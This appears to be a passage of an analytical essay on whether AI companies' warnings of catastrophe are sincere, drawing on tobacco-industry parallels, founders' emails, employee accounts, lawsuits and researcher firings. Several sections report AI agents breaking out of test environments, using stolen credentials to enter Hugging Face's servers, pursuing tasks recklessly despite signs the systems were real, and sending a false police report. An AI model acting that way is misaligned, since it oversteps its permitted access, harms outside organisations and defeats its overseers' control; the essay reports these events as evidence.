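Bender and Hanna would presumably choose something like the second row. They might say that someone who really feared for everyone's life would be unlikely to ignore a few people already getting hurt. Those who think little carries over would choose the first row, because fear of lawsuits and lost profits is enough to explain concealment, and sincere companies have that fear too. A survey of companies can't settle this, because nobody knows which ones are sincere.

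The type of concealment should affect which row we choose. If lawyers kept a study confidential, as they do in most large companies, the first row seems closer to the truth. If the chief executive told parents that a product was safe while knowing that it wasn't, the second row would be more reasonable, because the chief executive would have shown that they were willing to lie when people's lives were at stake.

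The effect is smaller for a reader who is unsure whether the company hid anything. With the rates in the second row, confidence in the company's sincerity falls to 37% if it concealed a harm and rises to about 90% if it did not. A reader who thinks the two cases are equally likely, which is a defensible view of OpenAI, should end up at about 64%. So until the lawsuits produce more evidence, even the harshest figures in the table give only a modest reason to think less of OpenAI's warnings.

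### A warning can be insincere and true

None of this arithmetic gives the probability of a catastrophe, because whether a warning is sincere is separate from whether it is accurate. An executive who talks about extinction only to impress investors, and privately thinks it is nonsense, could turn out to be right by accident, while another could sincerely fear a disaster that was never going to happen.

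Bender and Hanna write that people who sell AI sometimes "seem to believe their own marketing", and that what matters is that they can sell it that way. So their argument that the warnings are false doesn't depend on the executives lying, and proof that every signatory of the 2023 statement meant it wouldn't refute that argument.

It isn't always clear what a signatory meant, either. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the 2023 statement but doesn't think AI could drive humanity extinct. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explains that he took the statement to mean that AI was a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking over. The headlines about extinction surprised him. He signed sincerely, but anyone who took his signature as a warning of extinction would have misread it.

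Sincere belief is still some evidence of accuracy if the believer has information that others lack. Hubinger can presumably examine models that outsiders have never used, so his opinion should count for more than a columnist's. But people who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely to join an AI company, where they spend their days with colleagues who expect the same. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An outsider with no stake in the company who saw the same test results and reached the same conclusion would add much more evidence.

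## Whether AI companies' private statements about catastrophe match their public ones

Cigarette makers' internal documents contradicted their public statements. While the industry denied that nicotine was addictive, a Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote in a confidential memorandum that the company was selling an addictive drug. Comparing AI companies' private and public statements can similarly test whether they mean their warnings of catastrophe. If executives privately dismiss the risk of extinction they warn of in public, the warnings are probably advertising. If they are more frightened in private, they have been understating the danger, though they would still have been far more candid than the cigarette makers, who denied that their product was dangerous.

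Very little of what AI executives write to one another about catastrophe is public. The lawsuits that made Meta's internal files public were about teenagers and privacy, so the plaintiffs had little reason to ask for memos on superintelligence. Most of the evidence is some old emails from OpenAI's founders and recent statements by OpenAI and Anthropic employees.

### Five companies compared

Most of the warnings in the table come from Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November 2026 to stop the development of advanced AI.

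| Company | Evidence that it hid present-day harm | What its leaders or researchers have said about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Strong: internal documents, and a jury finding that it concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation | Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges "many important concerns", including keeping human control over superintelligence |
| OpenAI | Limited: unproven claims in lawsuits, and several unflattering facts that it published itself | Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
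| Character.AI | Limited: unproven claims, and a settlement without an admission | No well-known warning |
| Google | Limited: unproven claims about early internal reports, and the same settlement | A Google DeepMind paper lists harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" |
| Anthropic | Very little | Dario Amodei puts the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25% |

Meta has the fullest record of concealment, and Mark Zuckerberg sounds less alarmed about AI catastrophe than the leaders of the other three large developers. The nonprofits' lawyers wanted the most frightening quotations, but the one they chose from Zuckerberg is mild, so he has probably said little stronger.

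Meta had more harm to users to distract people from than any other large developer, but its leaders talked about extinction the least. This is some evidence against the theory that companies talk about extinction to distract people from such harm. But Meta is only one company, and even if concealment and alarm were unrelated, there would be a one-in-four chance that the large developer with the worst record was also the least alarmed.

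There are also more ordinary explanations. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thought fears of AI taking over were overblown, whereas people who already worried about advanced AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has also faced far more lawsuits than the others, which is partly why so much is known about it. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has never had a large teenage audience, so its cleaner record may reflect its customers more than its honesty.

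A company that plays down harm to teenagers may also play down catastrophic risk. If so, people should be suspicious of Meta's calm about that risk rather than Anthropic's alarm. Testing this would require private messages about superintelligence from Meta's executives, and the documents made public so far don't seem to include any.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

The best evidence of what was said in private comes from a dispute between OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued Sam Altman and the company. In his *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025), he accused them of false advertising, breach of charitable trust and racketeering, among other things. The racketeering claims rest on RICO, the law the US government used against the cigarette makers.

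The dispute made some of the founders' early emails public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Three months earlier he had published the blog post in which he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. He was about as alarmed in private as in public. He was also already using the argument AI companies still give for continuing, that someone less suitable would otherwise develop it first.

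However, Altman had a reason to sound worried when writing to Musk. Musk had compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wanted his money and support. Musk accuses Altman of exploiting those fears to win him over.

A September 2017 email to Musk is harder to explain as flattery, because it could have lost OpenAI its main donor. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled the most powerful AI, and that the terms Musk wanted could give him that kind of control. They were writing about concentration of power, not extinction, but they clearly expected the technology to be dangerous in the wrong hands.

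These emails show that several of OpenAI's founders took catastrophic risk seriously before they had a product to advertise. The emails don't establish what Altman believes now, because OpenAI was a small nonprofit when he wrote to Musk, and people's fears can fade once they have a fortune at stake. Sutskever testified in Musk's case about his own complaint that Altman lied to colleagues, but that doesn't show whether Altman fears AI.

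### What employees say now

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many of the company's executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

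If Coxon and Marks are right, Anthropic's leaders understate their fears in public, which is the reverse of what the advertising theory predicts. But nobody else can check the conversations Coxon described, and he had just quit his job to raise the alarm. Marks still works at Anthropic and had less reason than Coxon to embarrass his bosses. He said he was speaking for himself, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both men made their claims in public posts while the company was preparing to sell shares, so a determined sceptic could dismiss the claims as more promotion.

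That explanation works less well for concerns that employees voiced earlier and anonymously. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a US government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. One of the report's co-authors said the level of concern was difficult to overstate.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is the most detailed recent account. Its sources are more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want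 the companies to stop training new models.

Public statements from both companies were already fairly alarming. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". So on the general danger, what Mills's sources say privately differs little from what senior people say openly.

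People at AI companies express more alarm about particular models in private than in public. An employee's report that an existing model can't be controlled would be much more useful to the government than an executive's forecast that AI in general may one day escape human control. Such a report matters to outsiders even if the company never releases the model, because unreleased models were responsible for some of the break-ins of summer 2026.

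Official statements have also been calmer than what individual employees say. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control and was not clearly on track to get one. Both statements can be true, since the first was about existing models and the second about future ones, but someone who read only the first would be much less worried.

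Mills's evidence differs from the tobacco memoranda because the Brown & Williamson lawyer did not expect the public to read what he wrote, while people who talk to a reporter know their words may be published and often want to change something. They could be exaggerating to force their employers to act. But there were many of them, and anonymous sources get no public credit for speaking out.

It is also unclear how much of this alarm the executives share. The judges in the tobacco case cared mostly about what senior officers knew. Several of the employees Mills describes complained that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, those executives are not hiding alarm of their own, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that senior people worry most. The companies may differ, or an executive may dread what AI will be able to do in five years without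 worrying about the next launch.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even when this costs money. In these replies, neither company disputed that employees are worried.

### What the companies disclosed about their own models

Tobacco companies suppressed bad results, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In OpenAI's case, a group of AI agents used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

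In September Anthropic published an assessment of four intrusions by its own models. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic faulted the models as well as the set-up, because they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A cigarette maker in 1960 would probably not have published a similar assessment of its own brand.

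However, the companies may have had little choice about disclosing the break-ins, because the victims were other organisations that could have discovered the intrusions and gone public first. A company deserves more credit for admitting something nobody else could have found out. The first announcements covered only a small part of the problem. According to the nonprofits' complaint, later reports said that AI companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. The number may have grown because the companies kept searching their records, which would be to their credit, or because they were slow to disclose what they had already found.

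Anthropic had less need to mention "Model 2", an unreleased model that it disclosed in August. The company said that its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work and that it didn't plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026). Outsiders might not have known about the model otherwise. But the disclosure doesn't show whether Model 2 is among the systems that Mills's sources fear.

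### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

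OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not described the violations.

The researchers published a four-page letter in October rejecting this account. They denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to a news site or doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

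Wang's account differs from Korbak's. She said OpenAI accused her of looking at an executive's email. According to her, she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Her account gives some support to OpenAI's claim that METR was not the reason for all three dismissals, even if she did nothing wrong.

The episode resembles Brown & Williamson's firing of its head of research, Jeffrey Wigand. But Wigand accused a former chief executive of lying under oath about nicotine, whereas the three OpenAI researchers have not identified a danger that the company is hiding. The firings also can't have been meant to stop METR's report, because it was already out.

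The dismissals could still make future concealment easier. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use them to justify giving outside auditors less access, and they say that current employees have become afraid to speak. An employee who sees a security guard walk a colleague out will probably hesitate to send an outside auditor a worrying result, whatever the real reason for the firing. OpenAI may have good reasons, such as avoiding a lawsuit, to keep the details private, but until it releases them, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. They can more easily see whether METR and other auditors keep their access.

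### Belief without matching conduct

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The centre also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. According to the new statement, Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

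More than a thousand people signed within a week, including people who disagree widely about AI. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. David Krueger, the researcher who told Canadian MPs that the warnings are not a publicity stunt, also signed. So a person can believe that Anthropic's fears are well founded and still find its behaviour indefensible.

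The centre makes three main charges, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as one of the company's core advantages.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing dangerous models, by dropping commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken bills on AI safety.

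These are charges of hypocrisy rather than of hidden knowledge. The centre relies on Anthropic having described the danger openly, whereas cigarette makers kept their research on nicotine from the public. The centre's evidence for the first two charges is also largely public, because anybody can read a prospectus or compare two versions of a published policy. It comes closest to alleging secrecy when it claims that the company weakened its pledges "quietly".

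A leaked memo could prove that a company hid what it knew, but not that it did too little given what it believed, because that depends on what a company with those beliefs ought to do. The cigarette maker Liggett may have been sincere in admitting that smoking causes cancer, but few people would admire it for continuing to sell cigarettes.

Conduct can still be evidence of belief when acting on the belief would take little sacrifice. Anthropic could lose its lead by pausing, so its decision to give up an unconditional promise to pause is only weak evidence that Amodei's fears have faded. Lobbying against a safety bill would be stronger evidence if the bill was well designed and applied equally to competitors, but a company that feared catastrophe might also oppose a badly drafted bill.

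Anthropic has answered similar criticism by explaining why it carries on. In a June 2026 blog post, it argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", as quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. In September, a spokesperson said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. In November, Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

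The argument about competitors has some support. When the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's models over the limits the company had set on their use, OpenAI announced its own deal with the military within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A company that holds back alone may lose the contract and achieve nothing else. But every competitor can make the same argument, including the least careful one, and none can show that it would stop if the others did.

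Anthropic's calls for restraint are also less definite than they may seem. News outlets reported that the June post urged an industry-wide pause. But *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for one, points out that the company said only that it would be good for the world "to have the option" to slow down or pause. ControlAI calls the wording deliberately vague. Whether or not Anthropic meant it to be, the wording does not commit the company to any action.

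Outside assessors rate Anthropic's conduct as better than its competitors' but still poor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ in the summer of 2026, the highest overall grade of any company it assessed, and gave OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Even Coxon doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners on safety now, but he fears that competition will eventually make it do so.

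OpenAI is the clearest recent example of a company acting on its warnings. In the autumn of 2026, it said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The announcement came after Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, so the pause may have been partly a legal tactic. But pausing costs a company like OpenAI a lot of money, and an executive who thought the danger was imaginary would have looked for a cheaper tactic.

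### How the companies' warnings became evidence against them

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their suit relies on California's law against unfair competition, which also covers unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building superintelligence and letting AI improve itself among the practices they object to. The nonprofits also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or comfort.

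The nonprofits treat the warnings as admissions. They argue that the companies' leaders have said their technology could kill everyone, know that they have no reliable way to control it, and are building it anyway. In the tobacco case the government spent years proving that executives knew what they denied, whereas these plaintiffs can quote Altman and Amodei. The plaintiffs also endorse the warnings, writing "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" before citing independent experts who agree. The suit therefore depends on the warnings being true, a premise that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who regard talk of extinction as a ruse, would presumably reject.

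Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds like a dark joke. Amodei estimated a 25% chance of a bad future, but Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that he also gave a 75% chance that AI goes well. A judge may also hesitate to shut down an industry because of a forecast like his rather than a reported injury.

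The plaintiffs cite two events as present harm, the Hugging Face break-in and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. But they have to connect those events to the catastrophe they want to prevent, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* are sceptical that anyone can sue to stop a disaster before it happens. No court has ruled on the claims.

Even a suit that fails could make executives less willing to warn. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, point out that liability for a dangerous product often depends on whether the company could foresee the danger, and punitive damages often depend on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. The companies that warn most honestly therefore create the most evidence against themselves. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push executives to tone down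 their warnings. Lawyers who saw no legal risk in predicting extinction may reconsider now that plaintiffs have included such predictions in a complaint.

OpenAI also faces legal risk from reassuring users. The Florida Attorney General accuses it of disregarding experts' warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI could answer, without contradiction, that a chatbot can be safe enough for homework even though a future system might be catastrophic. But a cautious lawyer who had read both complaints might advise the company to say less about either safety or danger.

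The companies may also be sued for acting on their warnings. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, Bot Mutiny reports. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is probably why Anthropic's spokesperson asked for a "lawful" way to pace releases. This partly answers the charge of hypocrisy, because a company that stops alone may be overtaken by its rivals and may be sued if it agrees with them to stop. The government would therefore have to permit or order a joint slowdown.

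Companies also face pressure to disclose dangers publicly. VandeHei and Allen note that companies can defend themselves by showing that they often spoke about the dangers and worked to reduce them. Securities law also pushes companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. The company's lawyers presumably approved that statement as protection against shareholder lawsuits.

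If lawsuits that quote companies' warnings make it riskier to issue them, there will be fewer warnings and each will be more believable, but silence will be harder to interpret. As an invented example, suppose that 70 of 100 companies sincerely fear a catastrophe and 30 do not. While warning carries little legal risk, 90% of the sincere companies and 60% of the others warn, so 63 of the 81 companies that warn, or 78%, are sincere. If lawsuits then reduce those rates to 50% and 10%, 35 of the 38 companies that warn, or 92%, are sincere. But the number of silent companies rises from 19 to 62, and the share of them that fear a catastrophe rises from 37% to 56%.

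Amodei repeated his concern about the pace of development when Anthropic went public in late November, a week after the nonprofits filed their suit, according to Mills. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so investors, at least, had not yet penalized him for his warnings.
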